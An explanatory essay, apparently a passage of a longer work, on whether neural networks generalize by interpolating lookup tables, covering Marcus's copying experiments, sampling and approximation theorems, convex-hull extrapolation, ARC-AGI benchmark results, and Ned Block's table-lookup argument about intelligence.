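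The theorem doesn't imply that all learners are equally good in practice, because the functions people care about are not a random draw from all possible ones. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) shows that success on unseen inputs depends on how well a learner's way of extending its data matches the functions that occur. Any learner that reliably beats chance must therefore favour roughly the right functions before it sees the answers.

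Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, propose a very general preference for functions with short descriptions. Such functions are rare. A complete ten-input table takes 1,024 binary digits to write down, and in any given language fewer than one in a million of these tables has a description shorter than 1,004 digits. Expecting a short description therefore assumes a great deal about the world, though the assumption has served science well. It can also mislead, as in the circle example, where the doubling rule is shorter than the correct formula. Another way to fill gaps in the table is to assume continuity, which means that small changes in the input make small changes in the output.

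In a smoothed table, the smoothing supplies the assumption about which functions are likely, and everything the system gets right beyond its examples depends on that assumption. Calling such a system "only a table", as the deflating argument does, leaves out the smoothing that lets it generalize.

### Copying even and odd numbers

An experiment in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (Marcus, 1998) begins with the pairs 2 → 2, 4 → 4, 6 → 6 and 8 → 8. People expect 7 to give 7. But the pairs also fit the assumption that the function copies even numbers and subtracts 1 from odd ones, in which case 7 gives 6.

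Marcus trained networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten input units, ten output units and a layer of ten units in between. When he trained a network on all 1,024 numbers, it learned the task. When he used only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it failed on the odd ones. Given a string of 1s, it changed the last digit to 0. More units, more layers, a different learning rate or a different order of examples made no difference. Adults whom Marcus asked informally about a five-digit version consistently copied the final 1.

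The training procedure causes this. Each step changes a connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the unit it comes from. The last input unit was always at 0, so its connections never changed. The last output unit's target was always 0, and the procedure adjusts the connections into each output unit independently of the others. Learning to copy the first nine digits therefore had no effect on the tenth.

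Training on odd numbers in another task didn't fix this. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, both odd and even, and then trained it to reverse the digits of the even ones. It still failed to reverse the odd ones.

Marcus was careful not to call the network's answer a mistake. The last digit of the output was never 1 in its examples, so 0 was a reasonable induction. Half the table was missing, and "copy nine digits and write 0" fits the half the network saw as well as "copy" does. Marcus objected that people fill in the missing half differently. He concluded that human minds have machinery for variables, with operations such as "copy *x*" that work for any *x*, familiar or not.

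Jeff Elman, whose language network was one of Marcus's targets, accepted the result but thought it harmless. *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure* compares the networks to cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes and never develop the brain cells that respond to them. Elman argued that infants seem to do better than networks because they bring rich experience to the experiment. The comparison with cats is only partly convincing, because the network had been trained on the digit 1 in nine other positions.

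Elman also showed that networks can use a familiar word in a new position. He trained one on sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After 10,000 training trials, it predicted "boy" as a possible object of "talk to", because "boy" had otherwise occurred in the same contexts as "girl" and other words for people. The network did generalize, but by assigning a word to a known group. That is of little use in copying, where each new input needs its own new output.

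Other researchers changed the network or its input encoding. *Extrapolation in NLP* (2018) repeated the task with five digits. A simple network failed again, but a convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every position, could learn to copy. *Generalizing Outside the Training Set* (2020) tested different encodings on a related task, recognizing pairs of identical letters. A separate input unit for each letter prevents the network from extending the rule to new letters, while codes that share units between letters allow it to do so in part.

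Marcus had anticipated some of these repairs. In 1998 he considered a device that moves along the string and copies one digit at a time, and he called it an implementation of the symbolic rule. That label is debatable, but the shared weights and the moving device both add the assumption that every position works alike, which the even numbers alone do not establish.

### Do current networks go beyond their training range?

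In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), Marcus still regarded such failures as a central obstacle to progress. Results from 2026 are mixed and depend on what the training left out.

Language models can succeed at tasks whose answers they have not stored. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) tested them on rules for invented languages and searched bodies of training text for the phrases and answers from the tests. These seemed to be absent, so recall is an implausible explanation, although a more exhaustive search is still possible. But a new task can lie well within the range of the training data, so this result doesn't answer Marcus.

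Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, came closer to his question. They trained small networks on patterns such as ABA and ABB. After the ABB example "cat dog dog", the correct continuation of "pen cup" is "cup". In some runs, half of the words appeared only in the A role during training and the other half only in the B role, and the test swapped these roles. The networks failed this test with a vocabulary of 100 words but passed it with a larger one.

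Plain feedforward networks, the kind Marcus had used, behaved the same way. That counts against his claim that such networks lack the structure to learn general rules. But his test was harsher in one respect, because the last digit of the output was never 1 in his training examples, whereas every word in Li and Webb's experiment was the correct answer to some training example.

In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) tested a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on logic puzzles of the form "If A then B. A. Is B true?" It solved puzzles with familiar symbols but failed when a symbol that had never occurred in training replaced a familiar one. The explanation resembles Marcus's. Training teaches the network never to output the unused symbols, and the lists of numbers that represent them become so similar that the network can hardly distinguish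 the symbols.

The network handled new symbols once the researchers gave it a direct route for copying its input, trained it on a wide variety of symbols, and froze or regularly reset the lists of numbers. Lazić and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 unused reserved tokens. A small Gemma model needed about 5,000 further training steps to learn the puzzles with those tokens, compared with fewer than 500 with letters or adjectives.

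Much larger models still have difficulty copying. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to repeat strings made of two symbols, with lengths from 128 to about 4,000. All three made errors on a substantial fraction of the strings, and their accuracy often fell well below 50 per cent on longer ones. They also did worse on more repetitive strings.

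A person copying thousands of 0s and 1s by hand would also lose their place in a repetitive stretch, and we would call that a slip. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models are partly following a different rule, finding an earlier stretch that looks like the last few symbols and copying whatever came next. They found signs of this in small networks they trained. They also proved that a two-layer transformer can represent the correct rule, so training must be steering the networks away from it.

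The remedy was to number the symbols by row and column, so that each symbol sits directly above its copy. A one-layer network trained with this numbering on strings of up to 100 symbols copied strings 1,000 times as long without error.

Training that favors simpler rules can produce the wrong one, even when the model could learn the right one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies models that write out their reasoning step by step. Such a model can fit its training examples with a shortcut that relies on text from outside the current step, and it fails when that text changes. The model could also have learned the correct rule, but the shortcut was simpler. Making the model solve each subtask in isolation, without access to the surrounding text, ruled out the shortcut.

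## Dense sample points and approximation

A continuous function's outputs at some inputs limit its outputs at nearby inputs, and enough known outputs determine all the rest. For example, two continuous functions that agree at every fraction must also agree at √2 and π, which are not fractions.

The fractions are enough because they are dense in the number line. A set is dense in a space if you can find members of the set as close as you like to any point in the space. The fraction 1.414213 is within a millionth of √2, and using more digits of √2 gives closer fractions.

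To prove the result, suppose that two continuous functions *f* and *g* agree on a dense set, and let *x* be any point of the space. Because the set is dense, it contains a sequence of points *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃, … that approaches *x*. Since both functions are continuous, *f*(*xₙ*) approaches *f*(*x*) and *g*(*xₙ*) approaches *g*(*x*). But *f*(*xₙ*) = *g*(*xₙ*) for every *n*, and a sequence of numbers can't approach two different limits, so *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*).

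The result fails without continuity. Let *f* be 1 everywhere, and let *g* be 1 at every rational number and 0 everywhere else. The two functions agree on a dense set, but at √2 *f* is 1 and *g* is 0. Dirichlet gave an example much like *g* in 1829.

No training set is dense in this sense. A dense set in an interval must be infinite, because finitely many points leave gaps, and the middle of a gap is not arbitrarily close to any of them. When engineers say that their data sample a space densely, they mean that the gaps are small. Continuity alone does not limit how large a function can get inside a small gap, since a continuous function can rise to a million and fall back between two neighbouring points.

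We need a limit on how fast the function changes to say anything about its values between sample points. If its slope is never steeper than *L*, and no input is farther than *h* from a sample point, then the output at the nearest sample point is wrong by at most *L* × *h*. A dense set of sample points determines such a function exactly, but a finite set only lets us bound the error, and we must already have a value for *L* to calculate that bound.

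### A sine table with 91 entries

Before pocket calculators, people looked up sines in printed tables. Suppose a table has one entry for each whole degree from 0 to 90, and someone needs the sine of an angle in between.

The simplest method is to take the nearest entry, which is never more than half a degree away. Half a degree is π/360 radians, or about 0.0087. In radians, the slope of the sine is the cosine, which is never greater than 1, so the error is at most about 0.0087. The error nearly reaches this bound at the bottom of the table, where the sine of half a degree is about 0.0087 and the entry for 0 degrees is 0.

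Linear interpolation draws a straight line between the two neighbouring entries. In a sine table, the entries for 30 and 31 degrees are 0.500000 and 0.515038, so the line gives 0.507519 halfway between them. The true sine of 30.5 degrees is 0.507538.

To find the largest possible error, let *a* and *b* be neighbouring angles in the table, with *h* = *b* − *a*, and let *e*(*x*) be the sine of *x* minus the height of the line. Now compare *e* with the parabola

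*q*(*x*) = (*x* − *a*)(*b* − *x*)/2

Both *e* and *q* are zero at *a* and *b*. The second derivative, which measures how a curve bends, is −1 for *q* and −sin *x* for *e*, so for *q* − *e* it is sin *x* − 1, which is never positive. A curve that starts and ends at zero and never bends upwards cannot dip below zero in between, so *e* is never larger than *q*. The function *e* is also never negative, because the sine curve bends downwards between 0 and 90 degrees and so lies above the line. The parabola *q* is highest in the middle, where it reaches *h*²/8, or about 0.000038 when *h* is one degree (0.01745 radians).

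The line is thus more than 200 times as accurate as the nearest entry in the worst case, using the same table. The gain comes from knowing that the sine bends gently, which we can't infer from the entries alone. With *x* in degrees, the function sin *x* + sin 180*x* has the same 91 entries, because sin 180*x* is zero at every whole degree. This function is also smooth, but at 30.5 degrees it is about 1.5075.

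### How the number of points grows

The sine function has one input, while a function of a 28 by 28 pixel grey image has 784. If each input runs from 0 to 1 and we divide each range into tenths, we split the *d*-dimensional input space into 10ᵈ cells.

| Dimensions | Cells with sides of 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 100 |
| 3 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 784 | 1 followed by 784 zeros |

MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, has tens of thousands of training images of this size. That is enough to put one in every cell in four dimensions but not in five. In 784 dimensions, even a sample point at the centre of every cell would leave some points without a sample nearby. The distance from the centre of a cell to its corner is 0.05 × √784, or 1.4, which is longer than the side of the whole space.

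Networks nevertheless read handwritten digits very well. The usual explanation is that real images occupy very little of the space. Dejan's *Why deep learning works* reprints a passage in which the AI researcher François Chollet counts 256⁷⁸⁴ possible images of this size and points out that very few of them look like digits. The images that look like digits lie close to a manifold, which is a curve, a surface or the equivalent in more dimensions. The University of Maryland's *Latent Generative Models* (2025) similarly describes images of faces as a twisted surface within the space of all pixel combinations.

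A picture of a clock with a single hand may have 784 pixel values, but they all depend on the angle of the hand, so the pictures for all angles form a closed curve. A set of 360 pictures, one for each degree, covers this curve as well as the sine table covers its angles. The number of examples needed depends on the dimension of the manifold, which is 1 for this curve.

However, a learner benefits only if it follows the curve. Averaging the pixels of a clock hand at 12 and one at 3 gives two faint hands, while moving halfway along the curve gives one hand midway between 12 and 3. Similarly, every point on the manifold of digits is a valid digit, but the average of two digits usually isn't, according to a caption in Manning's preview of Chollet's textbook.

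### Exact recovery from points with gaps

A compact disc stores the height of a sound wave at 44,100 points per second and nothing in between. Those points are not dense, but they determine the whole wave exactly if it contains no frequencies of 22,050 hertz or higher.

The condition is that the wave is band-limited, meaning that it consists of sine waves with no frequency above some limit *B*. The sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon made famous in 1949, says that evenly spaced samples then determine the function everywhere if there are more than 2*B* of them per second. With *s* samples per second, the value at time *t* is

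*f*(*t*) = Σ *f*(*n*/*s*) × sin(π(*st* − *n*)) / (π(*st* − *n*))

where the sum runs over all whole numbers *n*, and the fraction counts as 1 when *st* = *n*. Each term is a ripple that has the right height at its own sample and is zero at every other sample. The ripples add up to the original wave.

The theorem requires more than two samples per cycle, which also explains what went wrong with sin 180*x*. That wave completes one cycle every two degrees, so the sine table has exactly two entries per cycle. Real recordings satisfy the theorem's conditions only approximately, because it assumes samples that continue forever in both directions.

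How many points one needs therefore depends on what one assumes about the function:

| Assumption | Points that determine the function |
|---|---|
| None | Every point of the domain |
| It is continuous | Any dense set |
| It has no frequency above *B* | Evenly spaced points, more than 2*B* per unit |
| It multiplies by a constant | Any one point except 0 |

The one-parameter network from the beginning belongs in the last row. It learned to multiply by 8 from a single example because it could only multiply by a constant. So whether a learner needs dense data always depends partly on how strong its built-in assumptions are.

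### What universal approximation theorems claim

Mathematicians also call neural networks dense, but here the "points" are whole functions, and the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs for the same input. In 1989 George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik and colleagues, proved early versions of the universal approximation theorem. The theorem is that, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any positive tolerance, some network of a standard kind stays within that tolerance of the function over the whole region.

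For functions of one input, the network that stored the eight times table shows why this is true. Its three units for the input 7 produce a triangular peak, which is 1 at 7 and falls to 0 at 6 and 8. At 7.5, the peaks for 7 and 8 both have height one half, so the output is half of 56 plus half of 64, or 60. The network therefore interpolates linearly between its entries. A network with 91 such peaks can store the sine table with an error of at most 0.000038. For another function or a smaller tolerance, we can put the peaks closer together. Close enough peaks always suffice, because a continuous function on a closed interval changes very little over short enough steps.

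So one can prove the theorem, at least in one dimension, by building lookup tables out of units, which makes it a poor argument against people who say that networks are only tables. It is equally poor evidence that networks can learn anything, though people sometimes cite it that way. It concerns what some network, possibly an enormous one, can *represent*, and doesn't cover data or training.

Marcus's copying experiment illustrates the gap. He trained the network only on even numbers. Some setting of its parameters would still have copied all ten digits, but training led to a different setting.

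The theorem also covers only the bounded region. A network built from units that replace negative numbers with zero has a graph made of finitely many straight pieces. Beyond its last bend the graph is a straight line, so no such network can follow the sine wave along the whole number line.

### Distance between texts

The distance between two angles or two pixel brightnesses is clear, but the distance between two sentences is less obvious. One could count the character changes needed to turn one text into another. Any two different texts are then at least one unit apart, so no other text lies within half a unit of a given text. A dense set must contain a text within half a unit of every text, so the only dense set of texts is the set of all texts.

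Under this measure every function on texts is continuous, so assuming continuity rules nothing out. Without further assumptions, no learner could do better than chance on texts missing from the data, just as with the empty rows of the ten-input table.

The argument depends on a distance under which neighbouring texts have similar continuations. The number of differing characters is a poor choice, because "The bridge is now safe" and "The bridge is not safe" differ by one letter but should have very different continuations.

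A language model has a more useful measure of distance inside it. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and its layers combine these vectors into new ones that reflect the surrounding text. Training adjusts the numbers so that words with similar uses tend to get similar vectors. Interpolation makes sense here because there are other vectors between any two, and the network's calculations on them are continuous. But the model learned this distance in training, so saying that it merely interpolates between nearby texts doesn't explain how it came to put the right texts near one another.

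### Sparse data or dense data?

DeLong and Chollet both say language models interpolate, but DeLong says the training data are sparse, while Chollet says deep learning needs dense data.

DeLong writes in *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, & Co* (2025) that a twenty-word string has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of having been written before, unless it is a quotation, a cliché or boilerplate. He admits that the "Deep Magic" is in how a model averages the continuations of similar texts. As an example of the limits, he asked ChatGPT for the web address of a scanned edition of Machiavelli's *The Prince*, and it gave him the wrong one. The example fits his view because an average of several typical replies may be a decent reply, but a mixture of several web addresses usually won't lead to any page.

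DeLong's account of further training is weaker. He treats reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, as something like prompt engineering, because he sees both as ways of steering the input into a part of the training data where the continuations are good. But rewording a prompt changes only the function's input, whereas reinforcement learning changes the parameters, so the same input can then lead to a different output.

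In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet says that deep networks generalize by interpolating on a manifold that they learn from a dense sampling of inputs and outputs. His view is compatible with DeLong's figure because texts can be very sparse among all possible strings of words and still lie close together on a manifold of much lower dimension, as the 360 clock pictures do.

Chollet concludes from this that networks handle only inputs similar to their training data. A network trained on a standard set of photographs will label a leopard-print sofa as a leopard. To land a rocket on the moon, he argues, a network would need tens of thousands or even millions of trial launches, while people can work out the physics and succeed within a few attempts. He describes a language model as a database of facts and small programs that a user looks up with a prompt. If asked to explain list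 sorting like a pirate, the model would, in his account, retrieve the explanation and then a program for changing the style.

Chollet is most pessimistic about discrete problems. In a 2020 talk, quoted at length by Palermo (2021) in *Talk Review*, he said that interpolation is useless for sorting a list or finding prime numbers, so a network would need an exhaustive sampling of the problem. A number is no more likely to be prime because it lies between two primes. The textbook applies this argument to addition. A transformer trained on hundreds of thousands of sums becomes very accurate but still makes occasional mistakes. Chollet blames the network's structure as a chain of continuous transformations, which he considers a very poor fit for steps like carrying.

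But continuity does not stand in the way of exact carrying. Let *s* be the sum of two digits and any incoming carry, and let *r* again be the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Then

*r*(*s* − 9) − *r*(*s* − 10)

is 0 whenever *s* is 9 or less and 1 whenever *s* is 10 or more. Two units are enough to compute the carry without error, and the digit to write down is *s* minus ten times the carry. The function is continuous, and it rises from 0 to 1 between 9 and 10, where no sum of digits ever falls.

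Chollet allows that a suitable network may exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. This is the stronger version of his claim, and only experiments can settle it. Some small networks have learned exact rules for a related kind of addition, so the claim can't hold for all discrete problems.

### Inside and outside the convex hull

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) disputed the idea that networks succeed by interpolating. Under their definition, which involves neither a manifold nor averaging, a new input counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training inputs, and otherwise as extrapolation. For pins on a board, the convex hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them all.

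In high dimensions, a new point almost never falls inside the convex hull of the samples, partly because nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99 per cent of the volume lies in the outermost 5 per cent of the radius. For points drawn evenly from a ball in *d* dimensions, Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem that roughly 2^(*d*/2)/*d* samples are needed for a new point to have a good chance of falling inside, or about 11 trillion in 100 dimensions. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) adds that if there are more dimensions than samples, all the samples lie in a flat slice of the space, which a new point will almost certainly miss.

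Real data behaved similarly. Balestriero and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs, and examined the 512 numbers it uses internally to represent each image. When they used 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, 90 per cent of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. The share fell to 26 per cent with 20 numbers and 1 per cent with 30. They conclude that successful networks extrapolate nearly all the time, and that the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is therefore a poor indicator of how well a network will do.

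They found that a low-dimensional manifold doesn't help. Even data on a single curve need exponentially many samples if the curve winds through many dimensions. A circle shows how this can happen. If 360 points are spaced one degree apart on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon with 360 sides, and every other point on the circle, such as the one at 30.5 degrees, lies just outside it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) illustrates extrapolation with a similar picture.

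If the radius is 1, the point at 30.5 degrees is about 0.000038 outside the polygon. That is also the largest error of the interpolated sine table, because both numbers measure how far a one-degree arc bulges from a straight line. This point is extrapolation by the definition of Balestriero and colleagues, though nobody would expect it to be hard. In terms of angle it is interpolation, because 30.5 lies between 30 and 31.

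Their result is therefore compatible with Chollet's claim, since by interpolation he means moving along the manifold. It is also compatible with DeLong's, since averaging similar texts doesn't require the new text to lie inside a hull. The result does refute the common assumption that networks do well only inside the hull.

Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) replied in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*. He took the activity in the last hidden layer of several typical networks and used another network to compress it into as few dimensions as possible. In the compressed space, most new examples lay inside the hull, and better networks needed fewer dimensions. So the same kind of network extrapolates in one description and interpolates in another. He also found that being inside the hull was not what mattered, the only point on which the two papers agree.

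This freedom to choose the description is a problem for anyone who argues that networks "only interpolate". If distance is defined so that every input the network gets right is close to its training examples, every success counts as interpolation and the claim can't be wrong. To make it testable, its defenders have to name in advance some tasks on which networks will fail.

### ARC-AGI

Chollet did name such tasks in 2019, when he published a test, now called ARC-AGI, made of puzzles that each have their own rule. A puzzle shows three or four pairs of grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns each input grid into its output grid, then apply it to a new input. The puzzles require only basic knowledge, such as what an object is. If networks need dense sampling, they should fail these puzzles, because each rule comes with only a few examples.

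According to *Deep Learning with Python*, language models grew about 50,000-fold between 2019 and 2025, but without extra reasoning at test time their scores on the ARC-AGI benchmark rose only from 0 to around 10 per cent. In December 2024, however, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computing power. Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), said that o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked, and that people would have to revise their intuitions about AI.

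Chollet attributes the jump to what o3 does after training. An ordinary network applies a fixed function once, whereas o3 works through many possible steps on each puzzle before it answers. In his 2020 talk, he had already recommended searching for a program that fits the examples. This method needs few examples, but the number of candidate programs explodes, and he hoped that networks could guide the search. He also had reservations about o3, which used enormous amounts of computing on each puzzle and still failed some that people find easy.

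The harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) identifies the year's main theme as loops that repeatedly improve a program for one particular task. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) reports 13 per cent on a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that uses no neural network and only searches for short rules, taking about 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle. A related program of theirs rediscovered known differential equations from sparse and noisy measurements, so a strong preference for short rules can substitute for dense data in that setting. Language models have since scored much higher, and by July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had scored above 90 per cent on both versions of ARC-AGI, according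 to Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games without instructions. Players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things out. People can solve all the games, but the best models at first scored below 1 per cent. Chollet said at the time that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported.

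The rise was very rapid:

| Model (2026) | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Chollet now says that progress has been twice as fast as he predicted, and he has brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). A Hacker News commenter quotes the prediction from Chollet's February post, in which he expected models to master the test in about a year and said that scores would rise quickly if the large companies targeted it directly.

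Defenders of dense sampling can use that last remark to explain the scores. A company that trains a model on thousands of similar games samples the space of games more densely. A hidden game may then be less new to the model than it looks, and the scores alone can't rule this out.

We learn somewhat more from how the models play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes earlier models that beat a level without learning the game, so beating it didn't help them choose the right actions afterwards. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games as logical rules, in a shorthand it devised. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels.

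The score of 62.7 per cent comes from a setup in which Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. When the same trained model had its earlier reasoning preserved between moves, it scored 98.6 per cent at the same reasoning setting and 99.9 per cent at its best. A large part of its success therefore depends on what it can store and reuse while it plays, which a description of the trained function as a smoothed table leaves out. Even if every step were interpolation, the model could combine the steps to work out a rule that was in no training example.

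Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs the test, calls the result meaningful progress towards generalization but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* adds that the games are closed worlds in which the same action always has the same effect, unlike in most of life.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the written rules vindicate his argument, made for years, that AI systems need explicit symbols. He also says that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or much about how the system works.

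## Block's table that could hold a conversation

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. Six years later, Claude Shannon and John McCarthy pointed out that a machine could in principle pass by storing a suitable response to every possible input. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, quotes their conclusion that a definition of thinking must take into account how a machine arrives at its responses.

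The philosopher Ned Block gave the first thorough version of this argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block argues against behaviourism about intelligence, the view that whether a system is intelligent depends only on what it does or would do. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

### The definition Block attacks

On the simplest behaviourist definition, a system is intelligent if it passes Turing's test. Block thinks this gives the judges too much power. They might reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical, or accept a mindless one. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the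 room so that she could talk to it in private.

Block therefore improves the behaviourist's definition by defining intelligence, at least in conversation, as the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says, including remarks that no judge happens to think of. Because the definition requires only a capacity, it also covers people who are paralysed or playing dumb, who could reply sensibly but don't. Block doubts that "sensible" can be defined without mentioning intelligence, but he lets the behaviourist assume that it can.

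This definition avoids the usual objections to behaviourism. A good actor can behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so pain can't just be pain behaviour. But it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence perfectly without being intelligent. Block set out to describe something that could behave intelligently without having any intelligence.

### How the machine works

Suppose the test lasts an hour, so only finitely many sequences of sentences can be typed. A very large team of programmers goes through them all and keeps the conversations in which one party replies sensibly. It helps if the programmers imagine a particular character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

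When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this until the hour is over.

In a second version, the programmers choose a single reply for each point that a conversation can reach. Unlike the random version, this machine computes a function in the exact sense, because the same sequence of remarks from the judge always leads to the same reply.

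The input to this function is the whole conversation, which makes the machine much more flexible than a list of stock answers. If the judge types "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, the machine finds an entry with the answer "Pradeep". It finds a different entry for a judge who typed "Michio", and does not store the name separately. McDermott adds that each entry must include delays, because a person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702.

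Block's argument has five steps:

1. A machine that looks up all its replies in such a table is possible, and it has the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever the judge types.
2. This machine is not intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence.
4. An intelligent being could have the same actual and possible replies, and would differ from the machine in how it processes information.
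5. So whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block calls the last claim psychologism. He says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and McDermott reports that almost everyone who hears the argument agrees.

The fourth step needs a little more than Block's description of the machine provides, because a table of sensible replies need not match any real person's replies. Block admits this, but says the programmers could use a psychological theory of Aunt Bertha to work out exactly what she would say.

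Block also extends the argument from typing to behaviour in general. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send the brain a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call them unintelligent for that reason. But only finitely many such series fit into a given time, so programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. A robot with this table could act like a person in every situation.

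### Is the machine possible?

An obvious objection is that the table would be too big to build. Block considers an estimate on which an hour's test would require more stored conversations than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviourist definition is supposed to say what intelligence *is*, and one conceivable exception refutes such a definition.

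Block's reply works against a definition but not against a practical test. Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, whom McDermott quotes, argue that Turing never offered a definition. In their view, he claimed only that a machine that does well in his test does in fact think, and a machine that can't exist is no exception to that. They seem right about Turing, but the inflating argument includes a claim about what understanding consists in, so Block's reply still has force against it.

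The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding to the definition that the system must reply sensibly without needing resources that grow explosively as the conversation gets longer. Block answers that adding this requirement concedes his conclusion, because it is a condition on the processing. He also finds the requirement unclear. Some version of his machine might qualify if a system only has to delay the explosive growth for long enough, but if it has to avoid that growth altogether, people might not qualify, because human thinking may also only delay it.

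Block also suggests ways to make the table smaller. The test could use Basic English, which has only 850 words, and the character could ramble or stop listening. The programmers could also add some of ELIZA's tricks. McDermott objects to such shortcuts, and his first ground rule for a fair version of the argument is that the table must be exhaustive. A program could save an enormous number of entries by storing the judge's name once and inserting it where needed. But it would then be doing more than looking up complete replies, just as the multiplication table with 78 entries needs an instruction to swap the inputs. McDermott argues that a program with enough shortcuts to be built would have to deal with grammar, meaning and changes of topic, which are the ordinary problems of AI research. We can't assume such a program would be as empty as the full table.

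Another objection is that the programmers must know in advance how long the test will last. Block replies that people have limits too, since nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years. One might answer that this is only because people get tired and die, whereas their ability to converse has no built-in limit, just as a child who has learned to carry can in principle add numbers of any length. Block accepts this difference between people and his machine. But describing it means separating a person's language abilities from their memory, motivation and lifespan, and a behaviourist can't appeal to inner mechanisms like these.

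### Is something wrong with the machine's behaviour?

Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but says the fault is in its linguistic behaviour rather than its processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. If he is right, Block's fourth step fails, because the machine and an intelligent being would differ in more than their processing.

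A reply of this kind needs a flaw in the machine's behaviour that the programmers couldn't fix by adding entries. Ignorance of recent news doesn't qualify, because the programmers could update the table. Block points out that an intelligent castaway who had missed the last 25 years couldn't answer a judge's question about the latest events in the Middle East either.

Repetition is a better candidate, because two judges who typed the same remarks to the second version of the machine would get exactly the same replies. McDermott therefore has to forbid the judges from comparing notes. But he observes that any system would repeat itself if someone could return it to its original state after each test and give it the same inputs again. We never see people repeat themselves this way because nobody can reset them. The programmers could also treat a whole series of interviews as one long conversation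 and write a table for that.

It seems, then, that Block can supply a large enough table for any fixed stretch of behaviour. A behaviourist who wants to exclude every table has to require sensible replies over an unlimited time, and actual people don't meet that requirement.

### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the machine shows belongs to its programmers. Critics could say the same of any program, including a truly intelligent one. He replies that if engineers give a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, the intelligence it shows is its own, just as a child's intelligence is her own even though her parents did a great deal to develop it. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, someone on the team thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

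Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves and plays them against the other. His moves are brilliant, but once we know his method, they are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The comparison fits a student who copies from an answer key, but not every system that learns from examples. The one-parameter network described at the beginning can multiply 13 by 8, although nobody gave it that answer. That doesn't make the network intelligent, but Block's complaint about the pun doesn't apply to it.

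In a note, Block says that his machine is unintelligent ultimately because its processing is too simple, not because it copies its programmers. It would be just as unintelligent if its table had come about through a cosmic accident, with no programmers to copy from. He admits that he can't say much about what is missing, but suggests that it may have to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving. He doesn't think his argument needs more than this, just as we wouldn't need a better definition of life to reject one that implied that paper clips were alive.

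That is a fair reply to the behaviourist, but it limits how we can use the example. We may be sure that Block's machine is too simple without knowing how much more a system would need.

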